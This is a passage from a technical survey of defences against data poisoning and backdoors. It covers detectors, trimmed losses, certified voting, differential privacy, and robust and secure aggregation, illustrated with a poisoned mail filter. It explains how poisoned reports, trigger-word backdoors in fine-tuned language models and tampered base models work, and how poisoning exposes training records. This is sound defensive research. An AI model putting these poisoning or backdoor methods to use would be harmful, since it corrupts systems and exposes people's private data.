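The clinic attack would probably pass the test for the same reason, and so would a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the messages. It can also reject correct reports about something new. If fraudsters did start imitating the clinic, the first honest reports of their messages would conflict with the older, genuine letters in the trusted set.

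It also takes a lot of computing. If one small training run takes a tenth of a second, a million reports take about 28 hours. Repeating each run five times to average out chance takes nearly six of the seven days between the operator's scheduled retrainings. Nobody could retrain a large neural network that often. The operator could instead test reports in batches, such as all those from one account. A batch's effect would also be easier to see than a single report's.

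### Cleaning from a few verified examples

An operator who has already confirmed some poisoned examples can use them to look for others. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten categories and two poisoned ones. It used a neural network trained on a different set of images to measure how similar each remaining training image was to the 22. For each training image, SAGE gives more weight to the verified images that are more similar to it, and the score is the poisoned images' share of the total weight. If the two poisoned images have a combined weight of 0.6 and the 20 clean images have 0.4, the score is 0.6. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5.

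Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images with three kinds of clean-label targeted attack, each at three strengths. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 and removed 769 to 995 images in total, so 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean. It reduced the success rates of the two stronger attacks from 75–100% to 5% or less. The table compares it with three other detectors on one of those attacks, over 20 trials.

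| Defence | Poisons removed, of 500 | All images removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |

EPIC stopped the attack as often as SAGE did but discarded 40% of the dataset. Deep k-NN removed only 225 images, fewer than one in 200, yet accuracy still fell by almost five points. Something other than the missing images, such as a difference in training, probably caused most of that fall and may have weakened the attack too.

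SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, reducing their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Those tests all used the same training settings, and SAGE lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. FLARE, another detector, reduced all four success rates to about 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

When Han and colleagues picked the verified clean images at random, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as when they took some from every category. They did not test what happens if somebody wrongly verifies a poisoned image as clean, or if an attacker who knows about SAGE makes the poisoned images less alike.

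The two confirmed poisons may also be hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this sort. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector catches 14% of those, the inspector must check about 1,400 images to find two, or about 14,000 if only 0.1% are poisoned. The method therefore seems most useful after an attack has come to light. Once the clinic has complained, for example, the mail filter's operator has plenty of confirmed false reports.

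### Looking for repeated patterns

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) detects poisoned data without needing verified examples. It is designed for models that learn from images paired with text. To teach a model something false, an attacker usually has to repeat it, for instance by attaching the same phrase to many different images. TraceGuard ranks the pairs by each of six measures of repetition and mismatch, then looks for pairs near the top of several rankings. It also sets how many pairs to remove, so the operator doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate.

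In tests with 19 combinations of attack and task, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next-best detector by recall removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After training on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 cases.

High recall did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned examples in one attack, but after filtering the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more than the 93.1% without filtering. In a separate test on the same attack, removing all the poisoned examples cut its success rate to 1.55%, so the examples TraceGuard missed were enough to make the attack work.

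TraceGuard also missed the poison in one attack at all four poisoning rates that Li and colleagues tried between zero and 5%. An attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could weaken it by rewording the poisoned text. In the worst case, this cut recall to 13% and raised the attack's success rate from 1.6% to 16.5%, which is still fairly low.

TraceGuard also removes clean data. It discarded 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free datasets from a single source, and 20% in a poison-free mixture of sources. If a detector for the mail filter discarded reports at these rates, the operator would lose between 50,000 and 200,000 honest reports every week.

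### Honest data that looks suspicious

Losing 1% of the clean reports at random would hardly matter, but detectors pick unusual reports, and some people's ordinary mail is unusual. Suppose 5,000 of the week's 1,000,000 reports concern mail in Welsh, and a detector wrongly flags 10,000 clean reports, including 3,000 of the 5,000 about Welsh-language mail. Its false-positive rate is 1% overall, but 60% for reports about Welsh-language mail and 0.7% for the rest.

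The filter then learns Welsh from 2,000 reports instead of 5,000 and will probably misfile more Welsh mail. Welsh speakers also become easier to attack, because an attacker now needs only 2,000 false reports that pass the detector to match the number of honest ones about Welsh mail. Li and colleagues warn that filtering may remove more data from some sources than from others and so change the make-up of the data. An operator can check for this by calculating the removal rate for each important group.

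An attacker might also use the detector itself to cause harm. Koh and colleagues mention that poison could cause a defender to discard especially good data, though they did not test this. In the mail filter, an attacker could file obviously false reports that closely resemble the clinic's letters. If the operator removes everything similar to a flagged report, it will also remove the patients' honest corrections. The false reports never reach the training program, but the filter loses its evidence that the letters are legitimate and may start to block them. SAGE removes whatever resembles confirmed poison, so it might be vulnerable to this attack.

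The operator can limit the harm by quarantining flagged reports instead of deleting them, and by requiring staff to approve any removal of more than, say, 5% of one group's reports. Staff should also read a random sample of the quarantined reports. In the earlier example with 10,940 removals, a sample of 300 would contain about 26 poisoned reports and 274 clean ones. If staff can see that a report is real mail with the wrong label, they can correct the label and keep the report. They should not treat a flag as proof that the person who filed the report meant harm.

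### Ignoring the examples that fit worst

Training with a trimmed loss builds the removal of suspect data into the training itself. The operator chooses a share of the data to ignore, such as 10%, and then looks for the parameters and the remaining 90% of examples that fit each other best:

> Choose w and S to minimise the sum of L(z, w) over all examples z in S

As before, w stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. S is any subset containing 90% of the training data. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so in practice the operator trains on everything, drops the 10% of examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest, and repeats until S stops changing.

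Dropping the points with the highest loss works well against crude poison. In the one-parameter model described earlier, training sets w to the mean of the data. With 99 values of 0 and one poisoned value of 100, w is 1. The poisoned value has by far the highest loss, and dropping it returns w to 0.

Trimming can increase the error when the poison is less extreme. Suppose 45 honest values are −1 and 45 are +1, so the honest mean is 0. The attacker adds ten more values of +1, which moves w to 0.1. The values of −1 are now slightly further from w than the values of +1, so the operator drops ten of them, all honest. The mean of the remaining 90 values is 20/90, or about 0.22. Trimming has more than doubled the error, and repeating it gives the same result.

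One filter in Koh and colleagues' study, in effect a single round of trimming, lowered the error on the Enron data by a few percentage points, but the attack still did serious damage. Trimmed losses are better suited to accidental mislabelling, which seldom forms a consistent pattern. They also create the same problem for Welsh speakers as outlier filters do, because a model usually has higher losses on kinds of mail it has rarely seen.

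### Voting among separately trained models

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated amount of poison cannot change a given prediction. The proof covers every attack of that size, including those not yet invented. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a proof by splitting the training data among sub-models and counting their votes. With 100 sub-models, the mail filter would work like this.

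1. The operator computes a number from 1 to 100 from the content of each report, using a fixed formula such as a hash. The number must not depend on any other report.
2. All the reports with the same number form one part of the data. Each part contains about 10,000 of the week's 1,000,000 reports.
3. The operator trains one sub-model on each part. The order of the reports and the random seed are fixed, so training on the same part always gives the same sub-model.
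4. When a message arrives, every sub-model votes on it, and the filter follows the majority. A fixed rule decides ties.

Suppose 62 sub-models vote "legitimate" and 38 vote "spam". Each inserted report goes into one part and can change at most one vote. Eleven inserted reports can therefore change the result to 51 against 49 at worst, and the message still reaches the inbox. A twelfth could produce a tie. In general, the number of insertions that cannot change the result is

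> (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one subtracted from the difference before halving if the runner-up would win a tie. Deleting a report also affects one part. Altering a report can affect two, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, so a certificate for 11 insertions covers only five alterations.

The operator can use this guarantee even if the data is already poisoned. If the votes on the actual data are 62 to 38, removing any 11 reports would not change the decision. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also extends to backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool the filter without poisoned training data.

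The method protects only against small amounts of poison. With 100 sub-models, a certificate can cover at most 50 insertions, even when the vote is unanimous. The attack on the clinic used 10,000 false reports, and covering that many would take at least 20,000 sub-models, each trained on at most about 50 reports. If the operator assigned reports by account, the certificate in the example would cover 11 accounts, but the attacker had 1,000.

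Other training methods can also provide certificates. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, and robust rules for combining updates in federated learning similarly limit the influence of individual updates. The next section discusses both.

### What certificates cost

Each sub-model sees only a small part of the data and so makes more mistakes, though voting corrects some of them. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for attackers who can insert or delete any images they like. The fifth column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified. The last column is the reported training time per sub-model, on one graphics processor, multiplied by the number of sub-models.

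| Images | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Certified size | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
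| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

The method loses little accuracy on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, and withstands hundreds of changes. It performs much worse on photographs. An undefended ResNet-18 reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even allowing for the different network, the vote loses roughly 25 points to protect half of the test images against nine changes in a training set of 50,000. Using more sub-models reduces both accuracy and certified size, because with 250 sub-models each one trains on only 200 photographs.

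Results improve greatly if the attacker can change labels but not images, because all the sub-models can then share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset. With 1,000 sub-models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi kept 89.0% clean accuracy and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels. The mail filter cannot rely on this restriction, because an attacker who sends messages to their own accounts and then reports them controls the content as well as the labels.

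The mail filter's larger computing burden comes after training. If one model takes 20 milliseconds per message, 100 sub-models of the same size take two seconds of computing. A server that could handle 180,000 messages an hour now handles 1,800, so the operator needs 84 servers for the 150,000 messages of the busiest hour. Energy per message rises from 2 joules to 200, above the operator's limit of 3. Smaller sub-models would use less computing and energy but might be less accurate. The operator could also reserve voting for mail where mistakes matter most. About 1,000 legitimate messages a day come from hospitals, so voting on those would add about 100,000 sub-model predictions a day.

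Voting makes the filter harder to interpret too, since the reason for a decision is spread across 100 sub-models.

### Later improvements

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses each part of the data to train several sub-models, so their training sets overlap. A poisoned report then reaches more sub-models, but the proof can use those sub-models' actual votes instead of assuming the worst case. At the same clean accuracy, this raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. If each part is used to train 16 sub-models, the total number of sub-models also rises sixteenfold, which is a large increase for a gain of a few points.

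The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, the number of poisoned examples a dataset of size N can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided it uses the learner that needs the least data. Better certificates would then have to come mostly from models that learn from fewer examples.

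Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a sub-model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changed labels it would take, which can give stronger guarantees with fewer sub-models. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, ten sub-models withstood a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 sub-models withstood 173. In some of their tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than any vote. Ten sub-models would also take far less computing for a mail filter than 1,000. However, the result covers only changed labels. The calculation is exact only for idealised, infinitely wide networks, so an ordinary network would match it only approximately.

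Sparse data remains a problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. When an attacker could change both labels and links, the data could be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were certified against even one change.

In practice, voting may protect a model better than its certificates indicate, because real attackers rarely find the worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which attackers altered 10% of a small language model's fine-tuning data. One attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% against a vote of 20. No certificate from 20 sub-models could have covered that much poison. However, the attack was not designed to defeat voting, so a better-informed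 attacker might do more damage.

### Why a certified decision is not a certified service

A certificate applies to one prediction, but a poisoned training set affects every prediction at once. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculated how many predictions an attacker could change with the same poison. One experiment used 50 sub-models, 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10 and an attacker who could insert five images. The individual certificates guaranteed that at least 7,268 predictions would stay the same. That count is valid because each certificate holds whichever five images the attacker inserts. But it assumes that the attacker could change all the other predictions together, and changing some of them may take different images. Chen and colleagues raised the guarantee to 7,854 by considering groups of predictions jointly.

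Five images might still change the other 2,146 predictions. The guarantee is also only that the rest stay the same, and some of those were already wrong. In total, 6,147 predictions, or 61% of the test set, were certain to be correct.

Suppose 80% of the mail filter's legitimate test messages have a certificate against 11 insertions. If live mail resembles the test set, about 200,000 of the day's 1,000,000 legitimate messages lack this certificate. Rare kinds of mail, such as the clinic's letters, are probably over-represented among them, because sub-models that have each seen only a few examples will often disagree. The operator should therefore calculate the certified share separately for each important group.

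The allowance of 11 reports applies to the whole training set, so if the operator keeps old data, an attacker who files two reports a week exceeds it within six weeks.

The proof assumes that the operator carries out the training as described, so it does not cover a dishonest contractor or anyone who edits the finished sub-models. It also assumes that each piece of poison reaches only one sub-model. If the operator starts all 100 from the same downloaded language model, a backdoor in that model could reach every one of them, and they could all vote for the same wrong answer.

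## Protecting privacy when contributors may be hostile

Some attackers want to learn whose mail the filter trained on rather than make it misclassify messages, and poisoning the training data can help them do so. Limiting what one report can reveal also limits the damage a false report can do, so the same defence can protect privacy and reduce the harm from poisoning. These aims conflict in federated learning when the server cannot see individual updates, because it then has no way to tell which ones are hostile.

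### Poisoning that exposes training records

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For the mail filter, the record might be a letter from the clinic to a named person. If the filter trained on it, somebody received the letter and reported it, so the named person is probably a patient. The attacker usually relies on the filter's confidence, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on.

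Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, tested whether poisoning makes it easier to tell if a particular photograph was in a classifier's training data. They trained image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, 25,000 photographs each, and picked 250 as targets. The attacker added copies of each target with a wrong label, then queried the finished classifier and guessed whether the original was also in the training data. Without poisoning, an attacker who wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the photographs outside the training data could recognise 7% of those inside it. Eight mislabelled copies of a target, 0.03% of the training set, raised this to 59%.

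Suppose the same rates held for mail, and the attacker tested 1,000 possible letters, 100 of which were in the training data. Without poisoning, the attacker would identify about seven of the 100, with about one false alarm. With eight false reports per letter, the attacker would identify 59, still with about one false alarm. Testing all 1,000 letters this way would take 8,000 false reports, fewer than the 10,000 in the attack on the clinic.

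The attacker has to know the target record, or something close to it, before training. That is an obstacle for private letters, but less of one for a clinic's standard letter with a name at the top. When Tramèr and colleagues ran all 250 attacks at once, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. An attack on one person would presumably have no noticeable effect on accuracy.

Returning only a label, with no confidence, does not solve the problem. *Chameleon* (2023) describes a poisoning attack that increases membership leakage even then.

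In property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of reports about debt collection. In *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), an attacker who controlled 9–10% of the training data could determine with over 90% accuracy how common a chosen property was. The attack in *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) was more successful with less poisoned data, and could also detect whether the property was present at all.

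### Why one record stands out

Adding many correctly labelled copies of the clinic's letter would not help the attacker, who needs the filter's output to depend as much as possible on whether the original was in the training data. The copies would make the filter confident about the letter either way.

Suppose, for example, that the filter gives each message the majority label of its three nearest neighbours in the training data. The attacker adds one copy of the letter labelled legitimate, one labelled spam, and a nearly identical letter labelled spam. If the patient's own report is in the training data, the three nearest messages are that report and the two exact copies. Two of these are labelled legitimate, so the filter classifies the letter as legitimate. Without the patient's report, the three nearest messages are all the attacker's, and two are labelled spam, so the filter classifies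 the letter as spam. A single query therefore reveals whether the patient reported the letter. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this attack always works if no other training message lies as close to the target, but similar letters to other patients could make it fail.

Neural networks have no such exact tie to break, but mislabelled copies have a similar effect. Training on them teaches the network that the target belongs in the wrong category, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier with an unusually strong influence. For one photograph of a ship, the network's confidence in the right answer was at least 99.98% with or without the photograph in the training data. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% with the original and between 0% and 2.4% without it. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore revealed that the photograph was in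 the training data.

Ordinary records lose the most privacy from this poisoning, so a patient whose letter looks like everybody else's can't rely on that for protection. Among the 5% of photographs that were originally hardest to identify, adding four mislabelled copies of each one raised the attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 43%, again with 0.1% false alarms. Records that already stood out became only slightly more exposed, because attackers could identify most of them before the poisoning.

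An attacker who supplies half the training data can expose the other half without targeting particular records. Tramèr and colleagues gave all the attacker's photographs the same label. The attacker could then recognise half of the victim's photographs while wrongly flagging 3% of photographs from outside the training set, down from 24% without poisoning. If two hospitals train a model together under encryption, for example, the encryption hides their records during training but does not stop one hospital from choosing its data to make the finished model leak information about the other's records.

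### Newer routes to the same information

Recent attacks need less access to the victim's data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Privacy Backdoors, an attack in which someone tampers with a model's parameters before publishing it. This changes the model's loss on chosen records, so that fine-tuning on one of them leaves a recognisable difference. The attacker then needs only to query the victim's fine-tuned model. The mail filter starts from a downloaded language model, so it could leak this way even if every user report were honest.

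In federated learning, a hostile participant can act in every round. In the attack described in *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025), this participant trains on target records with wrong labels and mixes in enough ordinary training to disguise its updates. If an honest participant holds the same record with the right label, their training keeps correcting the shared model. The attacker therefore looks for target records that the model continues to classify correctly, which suggests that an honest participant holds them.

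With plain averaging of updates, the attacker guessed membership correctly 89.7% of the time for Texas hospital records and 91.3% for CIFAR-10 photographs. An attacker who only observed was right 64.3% and 58.0% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the attacks, because Mo and colleagues report each attack's best round, which a real attacker could not easily identify. Most of the tests also involved few participants, and with one attacker, the attack weakened as the number of participants rose from eight to 30. It might achieve little against 100,000 phones, but a group of hospitals would be about the same size as the groups tested.

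Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, went further and reconstructed other participants' images. The attacker sees how the shared model changed in a round, then starts with random images and adjusts them until training on them would change the model in nearly the same way. The reconstructions of small pictures of digits and clothes were blurred but often recognisable.

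Poisoning can also make membership inference, which tests whether particular data was used to train a model, less reliable as evidence. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that an attacker can poison a dataset so that these tests give wrong answers, and that the tests that do better on clean data are more vulnerable. Someone trying to prove that a company trained a model on their letters may therefore be unable to rely on such a test.

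### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a set factor. Formally, a training method M has the guarantee if

> P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible models. The method has to involve some randomness, or the probabilities would all be zero or one. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.1, the factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105.

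Differential privacy directly limits membership inference. If an attacker flags 0.1% of letters outside the training data as training data, they can flag at most 0.1% × e^ε of those inside it. That is 0.11% with ε = 0.1 and 0.27% with ε = 1. With ε = 8 the bound is 298%, and a bound above 100% rules nothing out. Since the guarantee covers every dataset, it also covers poisoned ones, as Tramèr and colleagues point out.

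Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that the same guarantee limits the damage from poison. Let S be the set of models that block the clinic's letters, and let p₀ be the probability that training on clean data produces one. Changing one record gives a probability p₁ of at most e^ε × p₀. Changing a second gives p₂ of at most e^ε × p₁, and so on. After k changes,

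> pₖ ≤ e^(kε) × p₀

With ε = 0.1, a 1% chance of a bad outcome rises to at most 2.7% after ten poisoned reports, because e^1 is about 2.7. An attacker who wants at least an even chance needs 40 or more. From 47 reports onwards, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attacker's chance of success. An attack with 100 reports may still fail, and Ma and colleagues found that their own attacks fell short of what the theory allowed.

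The bound depends on what counts as one record. If each report is a record, the bound is too weak to be useful against the 10,000 false reports about the clinic. The operator could instead count all of an account's reports as one record, which requires more noise. Ten hostile accounts could then raise a 1% risk to at most 2.7%, however many reports each one filed, but the clinic's attacker has 1,000 accounts, too many for the bound to be useful. Repeated retraining also weakens the guarantee. By the simplest accounting, a report that stays in the training data for ten weeks at ε = 0.1 per week has a total ε of 1.

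Practical methods usually give a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. With δ = 0.00001, the bound for ten poisoned reports rises by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Differential privacy hides individual records but not facts about the whole dataset, so attackers may still be able to infer those facts through property inference. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) write in *Amulet* that they know of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against such attacks.

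### Tests of private training

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates how each example in a small batch would change the model's parameters, then applies the average change. DP-SGD first shrinks any change larger than a set limit down to that limit, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise. If the limit is 1, an unusual example that would have changed the parameters by 50 can change them by only 1.

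Early tests of differential privacy against poisoning gave mixed results. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) found that more noise made backdoors less successful but also reduced clean accuracy, and that the size of this trade-off depended on the training algorithm. They also tested PATE, in which models trained on separate parts of the data take a noisy vote to label examples for a final model. PATE also resisted backdoors, but they attribute this partly to splitting the data, which certified voting does too. A less demanding variant that protects only the labels sometimes worked better than full differential privacy.

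Waheed and colleagues have since tested DP-SGD on a classifier more like the mail filter. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on 67,349 examples to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Some examples contained a meaningless word as a trigger and had the label the attacker chose. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 |
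|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

DP-SGD nearly eliminated the backdoor with 67 poisoned examples but did almost nothing against 3,367. Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows the theoretical bound. The bound does weaken as the number of poisoned examples grows, but it cannot explain the success against 67. Even with ε = 1, it allows a 1% risk to rise to certainty after five poisoned records. The protection must come from the practical effects of clipping and noise, and other training methods might provide it without any privacy guarantee. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributes the protection to clipping alone.

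Clipping limits each example's influence, but many poisoned examples can push the model in the same direction. If the limit is 1 per example, 67 examples can push by up to 67 in total, and 3,367 by up to 3,367. DP-SGD is therefore a reasonable defence against a backdoor that needs only a few dozen examples, but it protects poorly against the attack on the clinic.

Clean accuracy was 95.8% without the defence or any poison. DP-SGD lowered it by up to two percentage points with ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 with ε = 1. A two-point loss would take the mail filter from 99% to 97%, below the operator's limit of 98%. Calculating and clipping each example's effect separately also makes training much slower.

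Rare kinds of mail probably lose more accuracy than average, as they do with outlier filters. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records.

For comparison, they also tested ONION, which deletes words that look out of place. It limited the attack's success rate to about 8% regardless of how many examples the attacker poisoned, and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. But nonsense-word triggers are easy for ONION to detect, and it offers no privacy.

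The formal guarantee may be improving. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the simple factor e^ε with a more detailed account of how DP-SGD's noise behaves. The new analysis certified more predictions on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD did. Both are small image datasets, so it is unclear how much the method would help a large language model.

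### Noise that each user adds

With DP-SGD, users have to trust the operator with their data. In local differential privacy, each user adds noise to their data before sending it, so the operator never sees an accurate individual report. This protects honest users from a curious operator but gives dishonest users more influence.

Suppose the operator wants to know what share of its 100,000 users have received mail from the clinic. Each phone gives the true yes-or-no answer 52.5% of the time and the opposite answer 47.5% of the time, which gives ε = 0.1. About 47.5% of the answers will be "yes" if nobody has had mail from the clinic, and about 52.5% if everybody has. To estimate the true share, the operator has to stretch this five-point range to cover 0% to 100%, which multiplies any change in the share of "yes" answers by 20.

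That multiplication also applies to false answers. Suppose the true share is zero, but an attacker makes 1,000 accounts answer "yes" without adding noise. The share of "yes" answers rises from 47.50% to 48.03%, and the operator's estimate rises from 0% to about 10.5%. Without the privacy noise, those accounts, which are 1% of users, could have raised the estimate by only one point. Choosing ε = 1 would limit the attacker to about 1.6 points but protect honest users less.

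Cheu, Smith and Ullman proved results of this kind for local differential privacy in general. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) summarises them as showing that even tiny groups of users can completely subvert such protocols. However, the attacker has to control the final message. In the example, an attacker who could only lie to an honest program, which then added noise as usual, would move the estimate by one point. A phone that its owner has modified can't be relied on to run that honest program.

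Local noise can also damage the model without reliably protecting anyone. In one of Yue and colleagues' tests, a participant was planting a backdoor in a shared classifier of clothing pictures. The classifier's accuracy was 58.9% without noise and 16.5% with the most noise tested (ε = 1.2). In early rounds, more noise sometimes made the attacker's reconstructions of other people's pictures more accurate. This is consistent with the definition of differential privacy, which sets an upper limit on leakage but does not guarantee that more noise will weaken every attack. The result may occur because noise slows learning and models tend to leak more early in training.

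### Choosing updates that agree

Robust aggregation limits the influence of hostile participants by replacing the average with something less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five phones propose changing one parameter by 1, 2, 3, 5 and 1,000. The average is 202.2, which the last phone determines almost alone. Three common alternatives are:

- the median, or middle value, which is 3
- the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, giving about 3.3
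- Krum, which picks the one update closest to its neighbours, here 2.

For a real model, the first two rules treat each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates. When set to tolerate one hostile phone among five, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its two nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total.

All three rules assume that honest participants mostly agree, so they may ignore unusual updates from honest participants. Yue and colleagues' results show how much this can reduce the shared model's accuracy. The table gives that accuracy when one participant only listened and when that participant reversed its updates to sabotage training.

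| Rule | Digits, listening only | Digits, sabotage | Clothing, listening only | Clothing, sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 82.0% | 49.5% | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Median | 63.3% | 62.3% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Krum | 59.2% | 53.2% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

Compared with plain averaging, the median lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 percentage points when nobody sabotaged the training and raised it by 13 to 15 when somebody did. Krum did worse than the median throughout, and on the clothing pictures it did worse than plain averaging even under attack.

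Robust aggregation can also leak more of participants' data. When the attacker only observed, every robust rule that Yue and colleagues tried made other participants' images easier to reconstruct. For Krum, a likely reason is that it passes on one participant's update, whereas averaging combines updates from many participants.

Mo and colleagues found that these rules gave little or uneven protection against membership inference. The table shows their attack's accuracy when all participants had similar data.

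| Rule | Hospital records | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| Average with added noise | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Median | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| Angular trimmed mean | 80.3% | 71.3% |

In a separate test on the hospital records, the attacker was still right 89.0% of the time against a version of Krum that combines several updates. The attacker keeps each hostile update within the range of the honest ones, so a robust rule may discard an unusual honest update instead. The last rule in the table, Mo and colleagues' own, drops the updates whose direction differs most from the others. It helped, but the attacker was still right about hospital records four times in five.

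The usual robust rules take little computation, but their guarantees weaken as models grow. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule with stronger guarantees whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data it processes. In its experiments, the rule stopped many existing attacks and barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The rule still has to compare the participants' updates, which is a problem if the server isn't allowed to see them.

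### Hiding individual updates

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it.

Suppose three phones have updates of 2, 3 and 5. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 70, and the second and third share 15. The phones then send:

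- first phone: 2 + 40 + 70 = 112
- second phone: 3 − 40 + 15 = −22
- third phone: 5 − 70 − 15 = −80.

The server adds these and gets 10, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel. In practice, phones draw the numbers from such a large range that a message on its own reveals nothing about the update. The protocol also needs a way to recover when a phone disconnects halfway through, since its secret numbers would otherwise stay in the total.

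The median of 112, −22 and −80 is of no use to the server. If the third phone's update were 1,000 instead of 5, the total would be 1,005, and the server couldn't tell which phone was responsible. This also makes it harder to trace a hostile participant afterwards.

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan describe a test on a keyboard that predicts the next word, in which attackers controlling two of 20,000 phones planted a backdoor that worked 94% of the time, despite secure aggregation and noise. They also note that medical projects often combine secure aggregation with differential privacy and give robustness a lower priority. In one experiment they cite, poisoning a tenth of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to worse than chance.

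One compromise is to add up the updates in groups. The server could divide 1,000 phones into 20 groups of 50, learn each group's total and take the median of the totals. Three hostile phones can then corrupt at most three groups, which is too few to control the median. But each phone's update is now mixed with those of a group of 50 instead of all 1,000, which gives it less privacy, and if ten hostile phones land in ten different groups, the median is no longer safe.

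### Proving that an update is within bounds

A participant can also prove that its update is acceptable without revealing it. RoFL and EIFFeL combine such proofs with secure aggregation.

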